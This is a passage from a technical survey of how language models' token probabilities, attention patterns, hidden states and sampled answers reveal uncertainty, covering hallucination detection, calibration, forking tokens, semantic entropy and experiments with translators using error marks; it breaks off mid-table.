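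Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used attention to detect unsupported passages. Their lookback ratio compares a head's average weight per token on the prompt, $A_{\text{context}}$, with its average weight per token on the text written so far, $A_{\text{new}}$:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a head divides its weight equally between a 500-token prompt and 50 tokens of summary. The average weight per token is 0.001 for the prompt and 0.01 for the summary, so the ratio is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or 0.09. With the same equal split and a 200-token summary, the ratio is 0.29. The ratio therefore depends partly on how much the model has written, and doesn't directly measure the share of attention on the source.

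Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so every token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each ratio over a passage and trained a linear classifier to predict from these averages whether the source supported the passage. The passages came from 1,000 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 2,655 answers to questions about supplied documents, all written by Llama 2. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and people who checked 70 summaries agreed with it 97% of the time. About half of the summaries contained unsupported content.

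The table compares the AUROC of this classifier with that of a classifier using the model's internal vectors from layer 28. The first four rows use passages whose boundaries GPT-4o marked, so each passage was either entirely supported or entirely unsupported. The last two rows use windows of eight tokens, which can contain both supported and unsupported text.

| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Internal vectors |
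|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answers | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 88.8 | 83.3 |
| Answers | Summaries | 85.3 | 83.6 |
| Summaries | Answers | 82.0 | 84.7 |
| Answers | Summaries, in windows | 66.1 | 57.7 |
| Summaries | Answers, in windows | 66.0 | 58.8 |

A separate model, trained on many examples to judge whether one text supports another, scored 76.6 on the marked summary passages and 58.6 on the answers. The attention classifier did well by comparison, but the scores in the last two rows are more realistic for a new task, where nobody marks the passage boundaries in advance. Chuang and colleagues did not compare their classifier with token probabilities or entropy, so we can't tell from this experiment whether attention is the better signal.

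For some heads, more attention to the source went with supported text, while for others, more attention to the model's own words did. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the second group keeps the text consistent. The classifier's results therefore don't confirm the simple idea that a model hallucinates when it stops attending to the source. When trained on answers and tested on summaries, the classifier had an AUROC of 82.8 with the 100 most useful heads of both kinds, and 75.4 with only the heads where more attention to the source went with supported text.

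The classifier could work on another model, but less accurately. Llama 2 13B has more heads (1,600) than the smaller model, so the researchers used linear regression to convert its lookback ratios into those of the smaller model. The classifier trained on the smaller model's answers then scored 73.5 on marked summary passages, compared with 84.0 for one trained on the larger model. *LEMON* (2026), which monitors new language models through their attention maps, still uses lookback ratios as one set of features.

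Chuang and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter model draft eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, then used the classifier to pick the one most likely to be supported. On 1,000 XSum articles, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing among eight drafts with the internal-vector classifiers gave no improvement, so the extra drafts alone don't explain the gain.

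### Newer tests on summaries

Output probabilities predicted summary quality poorly in Dinh and Niehues's tests on XSum. For summaries by Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation with quality was 0.139 for the whole output's probability and 0.236 for average entropy. For Llama 3.3 70B, both correlations were essentially zero. However, the quality scores were based on the probability BART assigned to each summary given the article. Dinh and Niehues acknowledge that the near-zero results may partly reflect BART's limitations in scoring summaries by a much stronger model.

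Some researchers have therefore turned to attention. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) argues that output probabilities can't reliably separate confident errors from real knowledge, and looks for better signals in the model's attention.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) combine attention with probability in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. They noticed that some attention heads usually put a lot of weight on the previous token, and that this weight drops when the model makes a mistake. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama 3.1 8B answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 put high weight on the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon".

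In each layer, their method picks the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then calculates a confidence score for each token after the first:

$$c_i = \alpha\,p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_i$ the chosen head's weight on the preceding token, and $\alpha$ a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the token's probability is 0.9 and the preceding token's confidence is 0.8. An attention weight of 0.7 gives a confidence of 0.73, while a weight of 0.1 gives 0.49. The method averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the output and takes the highest average from any layer.

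This method adds less than 1% to the computation and needs no labelled examples. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed 15 other methods across nine language models and 12 datasets for summarisation, translation and question answering. Averaging over all the heads in a layer hid most of the difference between correct and incorrect answers, so the choice of head matters.

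The result fits the finding that some heads in Llama 2 attended more to the model's own words when the text was accurate. Vazhentsev and colleagues' explanation is that a model falls back on general expectations when it hallucinates and so attends less to the immediate context, but this remains untested. They compared attention in correct and incorrect answers without changing it, so the drop in attention could be a side effect of an unexpected word rather than part of what produced the error.

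## Why can a model be confident and wrong, or uncertain and right?

A language model can give a correct word a low probability because other words would have done just as well, and a wrong word a high probability because it follows naturally from an earlier mistake. Both problems help explain why token probabilities were uneven guides to bad translations and summaries. Reinforcement learning can weaken the signal further by raising the probabilities of right and wrong answers alike. Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings largely solves the first problem, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

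### Three causes of a low probability

A model may give the word it writes a probability of 0.3 for different reasons. Two words may fit equally well, such as "begin" and "start" in a sentence about starting a job. The model may not have learned the fact it needs, such as the birth year of a little-known painter, so several years have similar probabilities. Or the choice of word may change the rest of the text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story in which Billy wakes up in either a hotel or a spaceship. Neither word is wrong, but they lead to very different stories.

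The surprisal is 1.2 nats in each case, and the entropy can be the same too. Telling the cases apart requires comparing the meanings of the alternatives, looking up the fact, or letting the model continue from each alternative. A word can also fit more than one description. For example, if a later sentence calculates the painter's age at death, the uncertain birth year is also a fork.

Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends declining to answer when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and looking up information or training further when it is epistemic. Neither response makes sense when a model is uncertain between "begin" and "start", because it can use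 either word.

### Competing wordings

A model can look unsure of an answer when its probability is split between different ways of writing it. Suppose a customer's change comes to ten cents, and a model gives "10 cents" a probability of 0.48, "\$0.10" 0.47 and "5 cents" 0.05. Each correct form has a probability of only about one half, but together they have 0.95. The split can also change the answer. If the probabilities were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, choosing the most probable wording would give "5 cents", even though ten cents had a total of 0.60.

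*Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) traces this splitting to how models learn. In each training example, one next word counts as right and every other word as wrong. If the training data translates "Ich werde anfangen" as "I will begin" half the time and "I will start" the other half, the model gets its lowest average surprisal, 0.69 nats, by giving each verb a probability of 0.5. With 0.99 on "begin" and 0.01 on "start", the average would be 2.3 nats, because the surprisal would be 4.6 nats whenever the translation used "start".

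The effect can be large in real translations, as the table shows with three examples from the 7-billion-parameter Tower model. The model's score for each translation is the product of its token probabilities.

| Translation from German | Human rating (0 to 1) | Model's score | Competing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief note on the press – Friday | 0.98 | 0.02 | Short 0.40, A 0.34, Brief 0.19 |
| Function: Switch to the next program step (display) | 0.97 | 0.00 | Proceed 0.12, Continue 0.10, Move 0.10, Switch 0.05 |
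| Fast delivery and good workmanship | 0.96 | 0.19 | processing 0.57, workmanship 0.30 |

Dinh and Niehues list all these competing words as valid alternatives. But the last sentence looks like part of a product review, where "good processing" would be a poor translation of "gute Verarbeitung". The top candidates at a step can therefore include both good alternatives and a mistake, and the mistake can have the highest probability.

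### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, across many answers, its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty answers with a confidence of 0.95, so a single confident error doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

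$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. The table shows the calculation for an invented set of 100 answers.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
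|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.10, mostly because of overconfidence in the top bin, but this value depends on how the answers are binned. Merging the first two bins lowers the ECE to 0.08 without changing any answers, because underconfidence in one bin cancels overconfidence in the other. The merged bin has an average confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.66.

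A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model above got 73 of its 100 answers right. If its confidence had been 0.73 on every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the confidence would not have helped anyone find the 27 errors. AUROC, the measure used earlier for hallucination detectors, tests whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, but it stays the same if every confidence is too high by the same amount.

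Calculating ECE requires one confidence score and one judgment of correctness per answer. These are easy to get for a multiple-choice question, where a single token can be the whole answer, but harder for a paragraph, which can be partly right and which the model could have phrased in many ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports on nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, even though most of their benchmarks supply what is needed to calculate it.

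### What post-training does to the probabilities

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or improves its reasoning, often by reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning typically scores a whole output and uses the score to change the probabilities of its tokens, while a constraint keeps the model close to the base version.

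OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known early evidence that training on human feedback can harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that this training makes them less so, even when accuracy improves.

A simple calculation shows why rewards might have this effect. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that learns by predicting the right answer does best with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Now suppose it earns one point for each right answer. If it chooses A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

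$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest when $q$ is 1. The model then chooses A with complete confidence and is wrong 30% of the time. The constraint that keeps it close to the base model limits this effect but doesn't remove the incentive.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration on more than 650 combinations of model, answering style and dataset, using models of up to 72 billion parameters. To keep different wordings of the same answer from competing, they sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by final answer. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

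Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were almost always well calibrated, and size made little difference. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that was also trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues think that ordinary training produces calibration because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its training loss. If answers with 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, for example, the model could reduce its loss by lowering their probability. To do this, it must predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, which is easier for a question about a capital city than for one that needs a long calculation. They proved only part of this account, but a test on Qwen2.5 models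 supported it. The better a small add-on could predict a model's distribution of answers from the question, the better calibrated the model was.

The account also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons step by step, since the model can't predict its answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were indeed badly calibrated, but underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, although many of the 50 responses gave other answers.

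In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding correct solutions to maths problems. Before this training, correct solutions generally had higher average token log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Afterwards, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller.

Jin and colleagues call this miscalibration. But the average probability of the tokens in a long solution isn't the probability that the solution is right, so the narrower gap mainly shows that the probabilities had become worse at separating right solutions from wrong ones. That matters as much as miscalibration to anyone using the probabilities to find errors.

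The effect was stronger when the researchers also rewarded low entropy and weaker when they rewarded high entropy. Losing entropy may not be necessary for good performance, because accuracy on a competition maths test rose more when they kept entropy near its original level than it did under ordinary training.

A model's calibration depends a lot on what its training rewards. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that a reward based on the model's own token-level confidence improved calibration without reducing accuracy on maths and multiple-choice tests. So we can't assume that every model trained by reinforcement learning is overconfident, but a base model's calibration is still weak evidence of how well calibrated the assistant built from it will be.

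### Why later tokens look certain

A model's uncertainty can disappear once what it has already written points to one answer, even if that text is false. This happened with GPT-4o's guess at the price of the lamp. Similarly, if a model is asked to name the British head of state and starts by writing that the current year is 2021, "Queen Elizabeth" is very likely to follow.

Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer was Robin Tunney, and for the first 33 tokens, continuations would have led to her more often than to anyone else. Then GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. After that, almost every continuation ended with the wrong actress. GPT-3.5 then credited Sara with a film she wasn't in, which fitted the answer it had already begun. Measured confidence was about 40% at the first token and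 about 100% at the last.

This suggests that early tokens might predict quality better than late ones. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on arguments about student essays. GPT-4o-mini wrote one argument for and one against each essay, and GPT-5-mini graded the arguments. In three of four settings, the range of log-probabilities over the first three tokens best predicted the overall grade, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.32. In the fourth, the median over the whole response did best, at 0.38. The correlations are modest, and choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results makes them look stronger than they are.

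### Changing a single token

The Mia Sara example comes from a method for finding the tokens that an answer depends on. Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one response to each question. At every position, they substituted each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the text 30 times for each one, and recorded the final answers. An abrupt change in the mix of answers from one position to the next marks a forking token.

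They did this for about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At least one clear change appeared in 63% of responses for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% for multiple-choice questions from many subjects, 27% for GSM8K, 7% for short stories with two possible endings and 0% for coin-flip puzzles.

Some forks were easy to understand. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation whose result was 8.9 m/s², the correct answer. At the next step it gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and wrote 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. Other forks seemed trivial. In a problem about the cost of electricity, the most likely answer changed from 3,528 dollars to 504 depending on whether an opening bracket or "by" followed "weekly consumption". Both answers were wrong, although the right one, 21, had been the most likely at the start.

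Small risks add up over a long response. If each token has a 1% chance of being one that would greatly change the outcome, only 22% of 150-token responses will contain no such token. Bigelow and colleagues estimated this percentage for each task from GPT-3.5's probabilities, and the averages ranged from 13% to 33%. A single response therefore poorly represents what the model might have answered. But checking one response this way took about a million tokens, and the results come from one older model.

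Newer work suggests that most uncertain tokens matter less than the ones in these examples. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 500 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B sometimes solved. In each solution, they picked a position where entropy was in the top 5%. They then tried every next token with a probability of at least 1% and completed the solution 128 times from each. The best and worst tokens at a position differed in success rate by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14.1 points at one position in ten.

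Much of that average gap could be chance. If five tokens all had a true success rate of 90%, the best and worst would still differ by about 6 points after 128 attempts each, or by about 10 points if the true rate were 50%. Some of the differences must be real, though, because a simple formula using the model's internal vectors could predict which token would do better on problems it had not seen, and could do so more accurately than the tokens' own probabilities. Using the formula to choose tokens also improved the model's chances of solving the problem. So high entropy alone is a weak sign that a token will decide the answer.

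Other studies of mathematical reasoning support the idea that a few tokens matter more than the rest. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) reports that replacing tokens it identified as critical improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from correct solutions instead and counts a token as critical if every likely substitute leads to a wrong answer.

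Critical tokens can look unimportant. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), the most common ones were variables, digits and signs such as "=" and "−". On one set of competition problems, 83% of the forks fell inside or just after a key step of the reasoning. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a small Llama model solving a problem about a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends", the model wrote a comma, and the solution that followed left out the host. When the researchers reduced the model's bias towards common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead, counted the host and got the right answer. "Invited" had been among the model's top three candidates before the change. This is one of three selected examples, and it doesn't prove that this token made the difference, because the researchers changed the model throughout the solution.

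### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy addresses the problem of competing wordings. A model answers the same question several times, and a second program groups the answers by meaning. In the standard method, two answers belong together if each implies the other. "10 cents" and "\$0.10" do, but "less than a dollar" gets its own group, because it follows from "10 cents" without implying it. One then calculates the entropy over the groups:

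$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the total probability of group $c$. In the example with probabilities of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, the entropy over wordings is 0.86 nats. Combining the two ways of writing ten cents reduces it to 0.20.

According to Liang and colleagues, the original 2023 method weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 version can count answers instead, so it also works with services that don't return probabilities.

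The method takes several times as much computation as generating a single answer, and a small sample can miss a rare alternative. An answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from a set of ten samples about 60% of the time. Liang and colleagues cite work showing that both ways of weighting groups underestimate the true semantic entropy. The result also depends on how accurately the second program judges meaning.

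The most serious limit is that a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. If a model has learned the wrong birth year for a painter, its answers may all give that year, which would make the semantic entropy zero. Liang and colleagues show a maths question on which a small Qwen model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, even though its internal vector resembled the vectors typical of uncertainty.

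Post-training probably makes this worse. Jin and colleagues found that their model's responses became less diverse as its entropy fell. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning to remove the effect of wording, and still found that post-trained models were overconfident.

### Scoring each word separately

The sigmoid head is a cheaper remedy for competing wordings, because it needs only one response. Softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, so "begin" and "start" can't both be close to 1. Dinh and Niehues leave the language model unchanged and add a second output layer that scores each token separately:

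$$\sigma(z_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}$$

If both verbs have a raw score of 3, each gets 0.95. The original layer still selects the words, and the new one only rates them.

The training data still marks one word as right and all others as wrong, so changing the formula isn't enough. Dinh and Niehues therefore train the new layer to give a high score to the word in the data and low scores to ten other tokens, but they avoid using likely alternatives as wrong examples. To identify these, they rank the original model's candidates by probability and look for a sharp drop. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05, the drop comes after the second candidate, so neither of the first two is used as a wrong example.

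The table shows how closely three measures followed the quality of translations from English into other languages, with Tower as the language model. CometKiwi is the trained quality estimator mentioned earlier.

| Translations judged | Ordinary probability | Sigmoid head | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower's own, into German | 0.148 | 0.468 | 0.562 |
| Other systems', general texts (average of 4 languages) | 0.058 | 0.217 | 0.377 |
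| Other systems', biomedical texts (average of 7 languages) | 0.098 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

The sigmoid head was much better than ordinary probability in every case. CometKiwi did better than the sigmoid head on general texts, which resemble its training data, but worse on biomedical ones. Its advantage in the first row may be overstated because the quality scores there came from a related automatic metric rather than from people.

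Much of the improvement doesn't require a new layer. Dinh and Niehues's earlier method, which combines the leading candidates' probabilities, scored 0.414 on Tower's German translations and beat the sigmoid head on its Spanish and Korean translations.

The results are less convincing for factual questions. Dinh and Niehues measured the average surprisal of the verdict, right or wrong, given the score. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the sigmoid head reduced this from 12.8 to 0.64 on GSM8K and from 9.4 to 1.70 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 would result in 0.69, assuming natural logarithms, so the sigmoid head did only slightly better than that on GSM8K and considerably worse on TruthfulQA.

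This is unsurprising, because the layer learns which words are plausible in a given place, and a common misconception is plausible. Avoiding likely alternatives in training also makes it harder to catch plausible mistakes such as "processing". The method needs access to the model's internal vectors and, in these experiments, to its training data, so outsiders can't add it to most commercial models.

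### What hidden states, probabilities and meanings reveal

Liang and colleagues compare four places to look for uncertainty: sampled answers grouped by meaning, the token probabilities, the hidden state (the internal vector from which the model calculates those probabilities), and what each attention head and feed-forward block adds to that vector. Attention weights belong to the last category.

Each of these determines the one before it. The separate additions sum to the hidden state, the hidden state determines the token probabilities, and the probabilities determine how often each meaning will appear. Each step can lose information but cannot add any, so a signal of error in the hidden state may be missing from the sampled answers, as in the Qwen example. Whether the lost information matters depends on the question. Discarding differences in phrasing helps, for example, when checking whether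 a model consistently takes the same side on a matter of opinion.

To measure how much is lost, they trained small classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The first classifier used 20 sampled answers and the model's main answer, and each later one added another kind of information. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two sets of trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA) and one set of multiple-choice questions (MMLU).

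| Information used | Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Sampled meanings already contained most of the usable information. Adding the heads and feed-forward blocks never raised the score by more than 0.009 for any of the three models tested, so attention weights added little once the rest was known. But each row of the table includes everything above it, so the table doesn't show how well token probabilities or hidden states would do alone, without generating 20 extra answers.

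Liang and colleagues also tested how much the phrasing varied among answers with the same meaning. This variation was only weakly related to whether the answer was correct, which supports treating differences in wording as noise when judging whether a model has its facts right.

For Qwen, the hidden state helped most in detecting confident errors, where token probabilities are least useful. But the classifiers needed hundreds of correct and incorrect answers for training, and those that used the hidden state also needed access to the model's internal vectors. All of them became less accurate as the model's confidence rose, so the most confident errors were still the hardest to detect.

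## Does marking uncertain words help people find errors?

Marks based on a model's uncertainty fall on errors more often than random marks would, but they have helped people little in experiments. The marks did not measurably help programmers or consistently make professional translators faster. Readers of medical answers agreed with the model more often when they saw such marks, but got no more answers right. Marks based on other people's edits helped programmers more, but had mixed results for translators.

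### How often do the marks fall on errors?

The earlier quality scores mostly rated whole translations, but a mark has to point to particular words. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested single tokens from three models in 12 translation directions.

They used three datasets. For DivEMT, professional translators corrected Wikipedia texts that the model mBART-50 had translated from English into six languages. For WMT24, annotators marked errors in translations by Aya23, a large language model with 35 billion parameters. The third dataset comes from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on correcting Italian and Dutch translations. It includes the work of six professionals per language who saw no marks. In DivEMT and QE4PE, every token that a translator changed counts as an error, even if the change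 was only stylistic.

Average precision measures how well a method ranks errors above correct tokens. The method sorts the tokens from most to least suspicious. Each real error has a precision, which is the share of errors among the tokens from the top of the list through that error. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only two errors among ten tokens rank second and fifth, the shares are 1/2 and 2/5, and the average precision is 0.45. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking of a large set scores about the proportion of errors in it, so the scores below are comparable only within a column.

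| Method | DivEMT | WMT24 | QE4PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Mean attention entropy | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Variance of surprisal with dropout | 0.47 | not tested | 0.26 |
| XCOMET-XXL, yes-or-no marks | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| XCOMET-XXL, graded scores | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Entropy scored about a third higher than random marking on DivEMT and twice as high as random marking on WMT24. Attention entropy scored barely better than random, as one might expect from the earlier results for averages over all heads.

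A method that does twice as well as random is still poor when only 5% of tokens are wrong. On WMT24, entropy reached an F1 score of 0.16 with the best possible threshold. A method could get that score by finding 30% of the errors, with only 11% of its marks on actual errors. On DivEMT, surprisal reached an F1 of 0.53, but marking every token would score 0.51.

The results also varied by language pair. For Aya23's translations from Czech into Ukrainian, entropy had an average precision of 0.20, four times the score for random marking. For its translations from English into Japanese, entropy scored 0.03 and random marking scored 0.02.

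XCOMET-XXL is a separate model with 10.7 billion parameters, trained on translations that people had rated and marked for errors. It normally outputs a yes-or-no mark. On the Italian part of DivEMT, 51% to 60% of the tokens that XCOMET-XXL and a smaller version marked were errors, but the two models found only 26% to 32% of all the errors. Sarti and colleagues got better results by adding the probabilities that XCOMET gives to its three error categories. The sum is a graded score, so a user can lower the threshold to catch more errors, though this also produces more false alarms.

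### Editors disagree about what is wrong

No method can score close to 1 against one person's corrections if another professional would have corrected different words. In the QE4PE data, one Dutch editor changed 7% of the tokens and another changed 34%. Entropy had an average precision of 0.11 against the first editor's changes and 0.41 against the second's, although the text and the entropies were the same.

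One English sentence asked why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, and the model translated the idiom literally, as making an extra jump. One Italian editor only replaced "salto" (jump) with "passaggio" (step). Another used an Italian idiom about somersaults. A third rewrote the first half of the sentence and specified that the people were iPhone users. All three editors saw a problem in the same place but changed very different numbers of words. Across repeated runs with dropout, the model's surprisal varied most at the first token of "salto".

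Sarti and colleagues tested how well people do by using each editor's changes to predict those of the other five. On F1, the editors averaged 0.41, compared with 0.37 for XCOMET and 0.32 for surprisal. Their average precision was 0.28, lower than the 0.33 for XCOMET's graded scores, but this measure puts the editors at a disadvantage. Their changes are yes-or-no marks, which can't rank the tokens, and this lowers average precision, as it did for XCOMET's own yes-or-no marks.

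Disagreement among editors also makes it hard to say which method is best. When the methods were scored against only one editor's changes, the confidence intervals of the better methods largely overlapped, so a different editor could have produced a different ranking. Sarti and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the six editors had changed each token. As they included more editors, the methods' scores followed this count more closely, especially for dropout variance. A word that many editors would change is more worth marking than one that only a single editor disliked.

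### Asking the model how sure it is

Some leading models don't return token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model how confident it is in a word. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared this stated confidence with token probability and entropy, using WMT24 translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by Aya23 and Llama 3 70B.

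They tried five ways of asking. In one, the model listed uncertain passages. In the other four, it rated every word or every token, using either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". They asked in separate prompts, without telling the model that the translation was its own. The table shows averages over the five languages for every measure except the token ratings that used labels. ECE is the expected calibration error explained in the previous section, so lower is better.

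| Measure | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama 3 | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Labels gave the best F1 for Llama 3, but for Aya23 only random marking did worse, so a method that works for one model may not work for another. Entropy was the best calibrated, but a measure with a low ECE can still fail to tell errors from correct words.

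Stated confidence correlated only weakly with the model's probabilities. The highest average rank correlation was 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.17 for Llama 3, and for some ways of asking it was slightly negative. Since both kinds of measure did about equally well, they may be finding different errors, so combining them could find more. However, rating each word takes a separate prompt, and the answers are coarse, with both models giving only multiples of 0.1 when asked for a number. Both models date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well newer models can judge their own translations.

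### Professional translators with and without marks

QE4PE tested whether marks help professional translators correct translations. Of its 42 translators, 24 did the main editing, six provided the earlier corrections and 12 assessed the results. The editors worked on 325 short passages from biomedical abstracts and social media posts. NLLB, a 3.3-billion-parameter model, had translated the passages from English into Italian or Dutch.

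Sarti and colleagues divided the editors for each language into four groups of three. The first group saw no marks. The second saw marks where the model's surprisal varied most under dropout, the third saw XCOMET's yes-or-no marks, and the fourth saw marks on passages that at least two of three earlier editors had changed. The fourth group's marks were meant to show how useful marks could be if automatic methods became much more accurate.

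None of the marks made editing consistently faster. Speed depended more on the translator, and those who were fast in a trial round stayed fast whichever marks they saw. In a final round, the translators edited more passages without marks. Compared with their speed in that round, two thirds of those who had used marks were slower with them on biomedical texts, by a factor of up to two, and two thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by a factor of up to three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that marks in a medical text prompt translators to check terminology, while many problems in social media posts are matters of style that are quick to fix. The comparison is rough because the final round had only 16 biomedical passages and 34 from social media.

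The paper also reports that the Italian translators worked significantly faster with marks, but this is doubtful. Its statistical model predicts editing time, and the coefficients for Italian with marks are positive, which would normally mean that those translators took longer.

Marks may have led people to edit more in some cases and less in others. The last column of the table shows the share of the marked text that translators changed without seeing the marks.

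| Language and marks shown | All text changed | Marked text changed | Same text changed without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, none | 5% | – | – |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 13% | 25% | 11% |
| Italian, XCOMET | 16% | 28% | 14% |
| Italian, earlier corrections | 12% | 37% | 18% |
| Dutch, none | 14% | – | – |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| Dutch, XCOMET | 9% | 24% | 28% |
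| Dutch, earlier corrections | 10% | 26% | 28% |

Italian translators who saw marks edited more than twice as much as those who saw none, while Dutch translators who saw marks edited less than those who saw none. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the difference. Each group had three people, so it could also come from differences between individual translators. Among the three Dutch translators without marks, one changed 2% of the biomedical text and another changed 19%.

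The last column also gives a fairer comparison of the marks themselves, because those translators saw no marks and couldn't have been influenced by them. They changed 6% of the text in Italian and 16% in Dutch, so we would expect them to have changed the same percentages of any text marked at random. All three kinds of marks did better than that. Marks based on the model's uncertainty did somewhat worse than XCOMET's, but they require no training on human corrections.

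### Did the corrected translations get better?

Other professionals checked 148 of the passages and listed the errors that remained. The table gives the average number per translator.

| Marks shown | Italian, major | Italian, minor | Dutch, major | Dutch, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
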